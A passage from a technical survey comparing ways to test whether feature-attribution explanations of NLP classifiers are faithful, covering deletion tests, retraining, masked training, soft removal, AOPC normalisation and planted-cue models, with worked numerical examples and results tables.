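With a beam size of 1, the search still reached a difference of 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per text, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. The random result is close to zero because each order and its reverse have opposite differences, which cancel out on average. They are opposite because deleting the top k words leaves the same text as keeping all the others, so comprehensiveness for one order equals sufficiency for the reverse order once the tests average over every k.

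The table is consistent with the idea that a method scores better when it runs the model on texts similar to those used in the test. LIME and SHAP delete many combinations of words and do better than leave-one-out, which deletes only one word at a time. But integrated gradients deletes no words and still scores slightly better than leave-one-out on comprehensiveness, so shared texts are not the whole explanation. Sampling noise may also account for part of the gap between SHAP and LIME.

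The obvious objection to the search is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. The search might exploit oddities of the test or of the model's response to broken sentences. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this in three ways:

- On tests that the search did not target, its results were competitive. It needed to delete 25.2% of the words to change the label, fewer than LIME (28.1%) or SHAP (36.1%), but its correlation with single-word deletions was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527.
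- When they added random noise to the rankings, its scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods, yet it stayed ahead on comprehensiveness even after many words had swapped places.
- When they planted known cues in the data, it found single planted words perfectly, as did LIME and leave-one-out. On a harder version that replaced common words throughout the text, its precision was 0.60, compared with 0.65 for SHAP.

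These results suggest that the search does more than exploit the test, although most of the evidence comes from other tests that delete words in the same way. Hase and colleagues also searched for explanations that directly optimise sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

Zhou and Shah answer the charge of circularity by arguing that if the test defines the question, the best-scoring order is the right answer. A deletion test needs only the text and the model, so any attribution method can run it in advance, whereas a model making a prediction has no access to the correct label before evaluation. If a team wants to know which words to delete first to lower the score fastest, it would be odd to prefer a ranking that lowers it more slowly.

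The reply is sound, but the four-word review shows how narrow the question can be. Of the 24 possible orders, those that score best on Zhou and Shah's target put "funny" second, as in "brilliant, funny, superb, wonderful". Averaged over one to three words, this order has a comprehensiveness of 0.067 and a sufficiency of 0.033, a difference of 0.033. The difference is 0.02 for the Shapley ranking and −0.02 for LIME's. A beam search of size 1 finds that best-scoring order.

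Yet the search ranks "brilliant" first and "superb" third, even though the two words have exactly the same effect on the model. A reader who took this order as a ranking of contributions would wrongly conclude that "brilliant" contributes more. The search also produces ranks without amounts, as Zhou and Shah acknowledge, so it cannot show that two words are equally important. It finds a good order for deleting and keeping words, but that order is a poor guide to how much each word contributes.

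Another way to examine a test is to find which attribution would get the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues studied a second measure, sensitivity, which is the largest change in an attribution after a small change in the input. An attribution that assigned the same numbers to every input would have perfect sensitivity but contain no information about the model. Sensitivity is therefore useful only alongside a test that involves the model's output, such as a deletion test, where the best order depends on how the model responds.

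### Head-to-head results

DeYoung and colleagues ran one of the first broad comparisons on text. They scored simple gradients, attention weights, LIME and random scores on each of their seven datasets. Five of the classifiers used BERT, while the classifiers for the two datasets with the longest documents, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, used older word embeddings. The random figures are averages over ten runs:

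| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: gradient | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random | Sufficiency: gradient | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
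| MultiRC | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME beat the gradient on both tests in six of the seven datasets, and it beat random scores in all seven. The gradient did slightly worse than random scores on sufficiency in three datasets. The comparison included no Shapley method. LIME was the only method that deleted words, so some of its lead may come from running the model on text with missing words, as the tests do.

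Attention weights did worse than LIME on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but they often matched human highlights better. On Evidence Inference, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the passages people had marked, compared with 0.014 for LIME, but attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. The classifier used on that dataset was weak, and DeYoung and colleagues note that poor models tend to show only marginal differences between rankings.

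The 2020 comparison by Atanasova and colleagues included a Shapley method, but its combined score counts agreement with human highlights, so it cannot show which method is most faithful.

Chan and colleagues compared the tests themselves. They paired each real attribution with random scores for the same text and counted how often a test preferred the real one, a measure they call diagnosticity. The real attributions came from LIME, leave-one-out, gradients and integrated gradients, with two ways of combining the numbers for each gradient method. They used 8,000 pairs for every combination of model and dataset. These are the averages over three datasets:

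| Test | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Steady rise as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Fraction deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Correlation with single deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Label change after deleting the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The figure in the last row is low mostly because the test usually ends in a tie. The test records only whether each deletion changes the label. When neither does, the result is a tie, which does not count as preferring the real attribution.

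The study assumes that the real attributions are nearly always more faithful than random ones. That is doubtful for the mean gradient, which did poorly in the planted-token experiments by Bastings and colleagues. If one in six of the real attributions were no better than random, even a perfect test would score only about 92%. The study also did not measure how well a test chooses between LIME and a Shapley method, which is much harder than preferring LIME to random numbers.

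Recent comparisons on classifiers add less than one might expect. Dhaini and colleagues scored eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, using soft versions of the tests that partly perturb tokens instead of deleting them. DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness, integrated gradients gave the simplest attributions, and Partition SHAP agreed best with human highlights. The 2026 comparison by Mihaila and colleagues measured only agreement with human highlights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that tasks and explanations are too varied for any single measure to be enough.

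### Letting the intended use choose the test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these disagreements come from more than measurement error. They break a test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the attribution's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the first two choices, so collecting more texts would not make their results agree.

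They show with an invented model that three common tests can reverse one another's rankings. The model has four features and scores 20 on the full input. Infidelity uses single deletions, and the other two tests use the top two features:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
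| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. Because an attribution can be interpreted in several ways, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test has to be justified by how the attribution will be used.

For the four-word review, the better ranking depends on how it will be used. Someone who can show only one word as evidence needs sufficiency at k = 1. The Shapley ranking does better on this measure because its top word, "brilliant", keeps the score at 0.86 on its own, while LIME's top word, "funny", keeps it at 0.60. If they can show two words, LIME's ranking does better. A developer looking for the single most influential deletion needs comprehensiveness at k = 1, where LIME's ranking also does better.

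Their own case study shows a limit of the argument. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in a credit-refusal notice, by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notice is a reason to choose a reference close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short. But the purpose does not determine how to treat interactions between factors. Crediting each factor with the effect of correcting it alone helps when two problems cause harm only in combination, but fails when either problem is enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting one changes nothing and both get zero. The same problem arises with the three words of praise.

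Their example also proves only that reversals can happen. Chan and colleagues found a real one in the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME last of four methods and leave-one-out first, while the fraction of words deleted before the label changed put them the other way round. The tests disagree less when scores are averaged over many texts. In Zhou and Shah's results, comprehensiveness and the fraction of words deleted rank the five standard methods identically, and sufficiency swaps only integrated gradients and leave-one-out. The choice of test may therefore matter more for explaining one decision than for choosing a default method, although tests that all delete words are likely to agree to some extent anyway.

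Researchers who see the results first can usually think of an intended use that favours their preferred method, so they need to record the use, the test and the cut-off before the first run. Averages over several cut-offs also need scrutiny, because few users want to know the mean effect of deleting 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a text. A comparison meant for several uses should report both tests and the random control at every k, so that readers can find the results that match their question.

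## Checking whether a deletion test can be trusted

A deletion test treats any fall in the model's score as the effect of the missing words. But a text with half its words masked is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts in the model's training data, so training does not ensure that the score is reliable. The score may fall because the gaps make the input unusual, even if the missing words did not matter.

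A reaction of this kind could decide which method scores better. Suppose a test on the four-word review uses mask tokens and produces the usual 16 outputs, except that the score drops by a further 0.10 whenever the text ends in a mask. LIME ranks the last word, "funny", first, so all its test texts end in a mask, and its average comprehensiveness over one to three words rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The Shapley ranking puts "funny" last, so none of its test texts end in a mask, and its average stays at 0.12. LIME's ranking now scores higher, although the classifier treats the complete review exactly as before.

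A deletion test can be trusted only if the model's response to the remaining text is evidence of how it handled the whole text. Remaining text that looks absurd to people is not a problem in itself.

### Evidence from masked sentences

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, followed one fragment of a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", as they removed its words in the order that integrated gradients ranked them. They did this once with the token for unknown words and once with plain deletion. The table gives the classifier's positive probability in percent:

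| Words removed so far | Masked | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| beautiful, images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| the same and "The" | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| the same, "The" and "and" | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Masking "The" and "and" raises the positive probability by 23 points. Neither word is negative about the film, so the rise is probably due to the odd input. The model gives the word "words" on its own a positive probability of 94.6%. Because the predicted class never changes, a test based on such a change gives this attribution the lowest possible score, whatever its quality.

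Crothers and colleagues also compared the classifiers' internal representations of masked and unmasked texts, averaging the outputs of the second-last layer to get one vector per text. On SST-2, where their texts averaged 12 tokens, masking two important tokens moved the vectors well away from those of ordinary reviews. The vectors for Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens, moved less per masked token, but about 70% of the tokens had to be masked before BERT changed its prediction. Part of this evidence comes from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances. An unusual vector makes the classifier's output harder to interpret but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

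### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for images in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). Applied to text, it works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test text.
2. Remove the top-ranked 10% of tokens from all of them.
3. Train a new model on the altered training texts and measure its accuracy on the altered test texts.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and with random rankings as a control.

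The new model has seen gaps throughout its training, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the features ranked highest carried more useful information than randomly chosen ones. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings on images.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the one the attribution explains. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains both "brilliant" and "superb", and the original classifier uses only "brilliant". A faithful attribution ranks "brilliant" first and gives "superb" zero. After "brilliant" is removed, the retrained classifier learns to use "superb" and is as accurate as before. The attribution then gets a poor ROAR score, even though it described the original classifier perfectly.

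Madsen and colleagues addressed this redundancy in 2022 with a recursive version for text. They mask a share of the tokens, retrain, and use new attributions from the retrained model to choose the next tokens to mask. In the example, the second round would mask "superb", and accuracy would fall once both words were gone. They tested four attribution methods on eight datasets with recurrent networks and RoBERTa, and found that the most faithful method depended on both the model and the task.

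Recursion handles the redundancy, but its later attributions explain the later models. The final curve therefore describes a chain of models, though a team may have deployed only the first. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since testing four methods at nine masking levels with five seeds requires 180 training runs. And because it measures accuracy over a dataset, it can't show whether the attribution for a single review is faithful.

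A retrained model can also learn from the masks. If a method tends to mask the end of positive reviews and the beginning of negative ones, the positions of the masks alone reveal the label. Accuracy then stays high, so the test undervalues the method's ranking. ROAR is better suited to finding which words in a dataset carry information about the label than to checking an explanation of an existing classifier.

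### Training on masked text

Another approach is to train the model once on incomplete texts, before computing any attributions. The team can then deploy the same model it tests, which is not possible with ROAR.

Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding copies with some tokens hidden, and called a model trained this way counterfactual-trained. Across six datasets, its accuracy was on average 0.7 percentage points lower than an ordinarily trained model's. The changes on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.5.

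They then scored explanations of both models on the 500 shortest SST-2 test texts. These were short enough for an exhaustive search, which finds the best possible score. The table includes LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction in place. Scores are in percentage points:

| Method | Comprehensiveness: ordinary training | Comprehensiveness: masked training | Sufficiency: ordinary training | Sufficiency: masked training |
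|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 56.3 | 49.3 | −0.9 | 2.7 |
| LIME | 52.4 | 45.8 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Anchors | 30.0 | 24.2 | 3.4 | 17.7 |

Comprehensiveness fell by six or seven points after masked training. Some of the original score may have come from the ordinary model's reaction to gaps. But the newly trained model may also have learned to rely on whatever words remain, which would lower the score too, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Masked training barely affected the comparison between methods. None of the seven methods that Hase and colleagues tested changed rank on either measure, and LIME reached 93% of the best possible comprehensiveness with both kinds of training.

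In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar built masking into the fine-tuning of models such as RoBERTa, which had already learned to fill in masked words during pre-training. They applied the procedure to 16 datasets and used statistical tests to check that masked texts had become in-distribution. They then scored nine attribution methods. Those that mask words themselves became consistently more faithful, presumably because the model can now handle the masked inputs they rely on.

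*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by the company Guide Labs in August 2026, applies the masking during pre-training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens at every level of masking, from none to all. The paper's definition of faithfulness requires such training, so an attribution for an ordinary classifier doesn't count as faithful even if it correctly predicts the effect of every mask.

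Much depends on which interventions the definition covers. The paper attributes an output to its input with a form of leave-one-out, masking one token at a time and recording the change in the logit. On the four-word review, leave-one-out misses the fall of 0.36 from deleting all three words of praise together. Guide Labs also wrote the definition around a model designed to satisfy it.

Masked training requires access to the training process, so it can't help an auditor who receives a finished model. It also gets the model used to gaps without guaranteeing that the model uses the same evidence in a masked text as in a complete one. A check on random masks may miss problems that appear in a deletion test, because the test always hides the words that matter most and random masking rarely hides exactly those words.

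### Soft removal

Zhao and Aletras introduced soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2023. Their tests remove information at random, in amounts that depend on the attribution scores, instead of deleting a fixed number of top-ranked words. The tests therefore use the scores as well as their order, and are intended to produce less extreme inputs.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a version for language models that generate text. After rescaling, each attribution score lies between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The comprehensiveness test uses one minus the score, so it tends to remove the high-scoring tokens. The two results are:

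soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H_remove / H₀

H is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original ones. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). H_keep and H_remove are the distances in the two tests, and H₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both results, unlike for the ordinary sufficiency score.

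Each random draw keeps some embeddings whole and sets the rest to zero, so the model still receives texts with missing words. The deletion is soft only when averaged over many draws. Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with missing words may differ from natural text.

They also found a separate flaw, which is that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, because the expected number of words kept equals the sum of the scores. On the review, dividing the Shapley values by the largest one gives the four words probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.83 of being kept. The test keeps 3.83 words on average, and the expected positive probability is 0.94. Halving all four probabilities leaves the ranking and the proportions unchanged, but the test keeps an average of only 1.92 words and the expected positive probability falls to 0.86.

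Huang and Chan measured the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Scores | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
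| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation. On soft sufficiency, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, largely because random scoring kept about four times as many words as most of the other methods.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average keep probability equals a target π. With π = 0.5, every method keeps half the tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and summarise the results with the area under the curve.

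The correction equalises the number of words kept, but the result still depends on how the scores were scaled beforehand. For the review with π = 0.5, if the scores are scaled so that the largest Shapley value is 0.99, the corrected keep probabilities are about 0.67 for each word of praise and almost zero for "funny". If the largest is 0.50, they are 0.52 and 0.44. The attribution is the same in both cases, so a comparison needs the same scaling rule for every method.

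### Results with the corrected test

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, every method beat random scores on average in the corrected sufficiency test, and none led clearly on both models. In the corrected comprehensiveness test, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but random scores beat at least two of the eight attribution methods on each. Huang and Chan plot curves that suggest the methods beat random scores only at fairly high values of π, above about 0.5. They could not determine whether the models need more context than a few words provide or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

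A test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave similar results. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.420 for comprehensiveness, attention 0.416 and random attributions 0.377. DeepLIFT, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored below random. Attention had the best sufficiency, at 0.619.

Grad-ELLM's lead is less secure than it looks. The method combines information from several layers, and Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each model and dataset based on performance on the same corrected tests, while the other methods mostly ran with default settings. On one of the two smaller models, the lead also depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.40. Without BoolQ, attention, DeepLIFT and Value Zeroing all have higher averages than Grad-ELLM.

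With that model, every method scored above 1.5 on BoolQ, including random attribution, which scored 1.89. A score above 1 means that removing part of the input changed the output more than zeroing all of it did. The all-zero input may give an output close to the original, or the partly masked texts may be especially confusing to the model. In both cases, H₀ is a poor reference point, and averaging these scores with those from other datasets gives BoolQ too much influence.

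Huang and Chan also ran the tests with each model's attention weights fixed at their values for the original text. This prevents the model from redistributing attention around the gaps, so the change in output comes mainly from losing the content of the missing tokens. With the weights fixed, no method clearly led on comprehensiveness. The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP, so it does not show how they would rank on the corrected tests.

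### Comparing one model with another

Researchers sometimes apply the same attribution method to two models and argue that the one with better deletion scores is more interpretable. Unusual inputs are a bigger problem here than when comparing attribution methods, because two models may react differently to the same masks.

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of tokens masked before the predicted class changes, so higher is better. All figures are percentages:

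| Measure | SST-2 | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1: RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity: BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity: RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Prediction never changed: BERT | 35.0 | 9.0 | 88.0 | 5.5 |
| Prediction never changed: RoBERTa | 35.5 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 |

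On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same F1, which combines precision and recall, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of the comments are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa kept its prediction throughout the masking for 86% of the texts, which may be the more sensible behaviour, but it lowers RoBERTa's fidelity score.

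Masking can also resemble an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a small edit to force a wrong prediction. One BERT classifier labelled an article about a vote on recalling the Venezuelan president as world news. An attack changed the label to business news by replacing "vote" with "election", and masking "vote" had the same effect. An attribution that ranks "vote" first gets an excellent fidelity score only because the classifier is fragile.

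Earlier work suggested that training on adversarial examples makes models more interpretable, and that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers on four kinds of attack and found no consistent effect. On Civil Comments, BERT's fidelity on ordinary texts rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack. On SST-2, it stayed between 45.4 and 49.9, close to the original 49.1. Every test used integrated gradients as the attribution method.

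They also cite a finding by Zafar and colleagues that untrained models get fidelity scores well above those for random masking. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything sensible. This is not necessarily a fault in the test, since an attribution can correctly describe an untrained network. Crothers and colleagues propose calling what the test measures "sensitivity to iterative masking" and advise against using it to compare the interpretability of different models.

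### Why the range of AOPC differs

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that AOPC, the average fall in a model's output over successive deletions, can differ between models even when both attributions are perfect. One of the paper's example models adds up four features with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and another uses weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1 when all the features are present, and the weights are the correct attributions.

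Removing features one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

Interactions between features also change the range. In two other models, the output depends on two pairs of features. The best possible comprehensiveness is 0.60 when either feature in a pair is enough and 0.925 when both are necessary.

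The four-word review has a similar problem. An additive classifier that always adds 0.12 for each word of praise and 0.10 for "funny" has the same Shapley values as the original. The Shapley ranking's comprehensiveness, averaged over one to three deletions, is 0.12 on the original classifier and 0.24 on the additive one. No other ranking scores higher on either classifier, so the doubled score does not mean the explanation is better.

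Edin and colleagues found equally large differences in real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

### Normalising the scores

The remedy is to compare each score with the lowest and highest that any order of words could achieve on the same text and model:

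normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For comprehensiveness, 0 is the worst order and 1 is the best. The original four-word classifier gives these values, averaged over one to three deleted words:

| Position of "funny" | Raw comprehensiveness | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| fourth (Shapley) | 0.120 | 1.00 |
| first (LIME) | 0.100 | 0.77 |
| second | 0.067 | 0.38 |
| third | 0.033 | 0.00 |
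| random, on average | 0.080 | 0.54 |

LIME's 0.10 becomes (0.10 − 0.033) / (0.12 − 0.033), or 0.77. In the last row, a random order already scores 0.54, so a normalised score of 0.5 does not mean that a method is halfway between random and perfect.

Sufficiency has the same limits, because the sufficiency of an order equals the comprehensiveness of its reverse. Normalisation changes LIME's sufficiency from 0.12 to 1, the worst possible value, and Shapley's from 0.10 to 0.77. The two tests still conflict after normalisation.

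Normalisation removes some differences in how papers compute AOPC. Dividing by a different number of steps changes the score and both limits in the same proportion, so the normalised score stays the same. Including the step that deletes every word doesn't change it either. On the review, including that step raises LIME's raw score from 0.10 to 0.19, but the limits shift too, and the normalised score is still 0.77.

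Finding the limits can take a lot of computation. Edin and colleagues check all deletion orders for texts of up to 12 words. The number of orders grows quickly with length, reaching 479 million for 12 words, but those orders involve only 4,096 different texts. A program that stores the model's output for each of these texts can find both limits without running the model again.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use Zhou and Shah's beam search, once to find the highest score and once to find the lowest. With N words and a beam size of B, this takes about B × N² model calls. A beam size of 5 worked for most of their datasets. With BERT, finding both limits took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. AG News, a dataset of news articles, needed a beam size of 1,000, even though its texts were shorter than the Yelp reviews. They suspect that some words in AG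 News affect the output only when deleted together.

The review supports this suspicion. A beam of 1 begins by deleting "funny", because no other single deletion lowers the score. It never finds the order that removes all three words of praise first, so it puts the upper limit at 0.10 instead of 0.12. LIME's normalised score would then be 1 and Shapley's 1.3. Beams of 2 and 4 make the same mistake, while a beam of 8 finds the correct limit. Edin and colleagues suggest doubling the beam until the limits stay nearly constant twice in a row, but here that rule would stop at 4. A normalised score above 1 is a sign that the search has missed a better order. It is worth trying a much larger beam on a few texts before relying on the limits.

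Normalisation mostly affects how models rank against each other, and has less effect on how attribution methods rank. Edin and colleagues scored eight attribution methods on classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. On long Yelp reviews, τ for sufficiency was 0.47 for the model rankings and 0.97 for the attribution-method rankings. On AG News, the corresponding figures for comprehensiveness were 0.25 and 0.90.

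Normalisation can't change the order of the methods for a single text and model, but it can over many texts because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. The lowest τ for methods was 0.81, on sentence pairs, so researchers comparing LIME with SHAP on one model can usually skip normalisation, though some close results may change.

Normalisation has two limitations. The highest and lowest scores come from the same masked texts as the original score, so any effect of the gaps on the classifier remains in all three. A narrow range also turns tiny differences into large ones. On the additive four-word classifier, every order scores between 0.22 and 0.24, so an order that starts with "funny" gets a normalised score of 0 even though it is only 0.02 below the best. Reports should therefore give the highest and lowest raw scores alongside the normalised scores.

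### Pruned language models

Recent work still compares raw scores across models. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, studied pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it needs less computation to run. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They scored LIME and KernelSHAP by comprehensiveness and sufficiency on eight datasets, using 200 texts from each and three random seeds.

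They report that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, often while accuracy stayed high. The explanations' agreement with words marked by human annotators changed much less. They conclude that explanations of pruned models may stay plausible while becoming less faithful.

Some of the LIME results are difficult to read that way:

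| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0 | 0.836 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 16 | 0.501 | −0.003 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3 8B, TweetEval | 0 | 0.520 | 0.016 | 0.166 |
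| Llama-3 8B, TweetEval | 16 | 0.350 | 0.272 | 0.223 |

With 16 layers removed, Mistral does no better than chance on the yes/no questions in BoolQ. Its comprehensiveness is about zero, possibly because few words still affect its answer, in which case no ranking could score well. On TweetEval, which has three classes, Llama-3's comprehensiveness rises to 0.272 as its accuracy falls almost to chance. That rise is unlikely to mean that explanations of the damaged model are much better.

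On BoolQ, removing one layer from Llama-3 cuts comprehensiveness by three-quarters without affecting accuracy, and removing three more reverses most of that drop. LIME may have failed on the model with one layer missing, or that model may react differently to incomplete prompts. Raw scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that pruning lowers the models' confidence, which may itself reduce both scores. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.55, deletion can't lower that probability by more than 0.55, however good the ranking. Maistro and Ruotsalo, two of the researchers, also worked on *Normalized AOPC*, but the pruning study does not normalise its scores.

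The amount of computation is one likely obstacle. The study has 136,000 combinations of text, model and pruning level. If the prompts averaged 100 tokens, finding all the limits with a beam of 5 would take nearly seven billion model calls. Using a subset of the texts would take less computation, as would scoring a random ranking separately at each pruning level. If the random scores fell along with LIME's, at least part of the change would come from how the model responds to missing words.

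### Raising scores without better explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia and colleagues show how to greatly improve a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. This works because the test inputs look different from complete texts, so a model can treat them differently.

A small addition to the four-word classifier gives every ranking the same scores on both tests. The addition counts the masks in the text. If there are none, the original classifier runs as usual, so the output for the complete review is still 0.96. If there is one mask, the output is 0.50, and if there are three, it is 0.96. When the top-ranked word is tested, comprehensiveness masks that word and sufficiency masks the other three. Every ranking therefore gets a comprehensiveness of 0.46, equal to the fall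 from deleting the whole review, and a perfect sufficiency of 0.

Something like this can happen without anyone cheating. A training procedure that makes a model more sensitive to light masking could raise comprehensiveness by accident, and a team that selects models by that score would favour the change. The problem shows up in this example because random rankings score as well as LIME and the Shapley values. With only one word, normalisation would fail visibly, since the highest and lowest possible scores are equal and the formula divides by zero.

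### Checks for any deletion test

1. Run the model on texts with every word removed, at several lengths. If it strongly favours one class, analyse the texts from each class separately, because deletions may never change the prediction for texts in the favoured class.
2. Mask random words and plot accuracy against the share masked. If training is possible, do the same for a copy trained on masked text. A large gap between the two curves means that unfamiliar inputs, as well as lost information, are lowering the original model's accuracy.
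3. Score random rankings on every model, with every removal operator and at every number of deleted words. For soft tests, shuffle each method's own scores among the words, which keeps the expected number of retained words the same.
4. Repeat the comparison with a second removal operator, and on the copy trained on masked text if there is one. A lead that disappears under either change is weak evidence for a method.
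5. Plot the model's score after each deletion for a sample of texts. Look for sudden drops when a neutral word goes, and for scores that recover as more words disappear.
6. In a soft test, report the expected number of words kept and use the same scaling and the same targets for every method. Check whether any dataset has results above 1 before averaging.
7. Avoid comparing raw scores across models, including two training runs of the same architecture. If the comparison is necessary, report normalised scores with their limits, the random scores, each model's accuracy and its average confidence on complete texts.
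8. Keep the texts used for tuning an attribution method separate from those used for scoring it, and give competing methods the same opportunity to tune.

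## Testing on models whose reasons are known

A deletion test scores an attribution by how the model responds to text with words removed, which may have little to do with how it handled the original. An alternative is to train a model to rely on something specific, such as a planted word, and then check whether each attribution method finds it. The test texts stay whole, and researchers don't have to guess which words mattered. Sarpong and Commey value this approach because it provides controlled evidence of what the model relies on, which human annotations cannot provide.

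### Planting a cue and proving that the model uses it

Bastings and colleagues set out a procedure for text classifiers in six steps:

1. Choose the kind of cue. One planted token may determine the label, or two tokens may determine it only when they appear together or according to their order.
2. Copy some training texts, insert the cue at random positions and give each copy the label that the cue dictates. Add the copies to the original data, making it 20% larger. Build a separate test set in which every text contains a cue.
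3. Train one model on the mixed data and another, with the same architecture, on the original data. Check that they do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
4. Prove that the first model uses the cue.
5. Run every attribution method on the first model's predictions for the texts with cues.
6. Measure how many of the top-ranked tokens belong to the cue.

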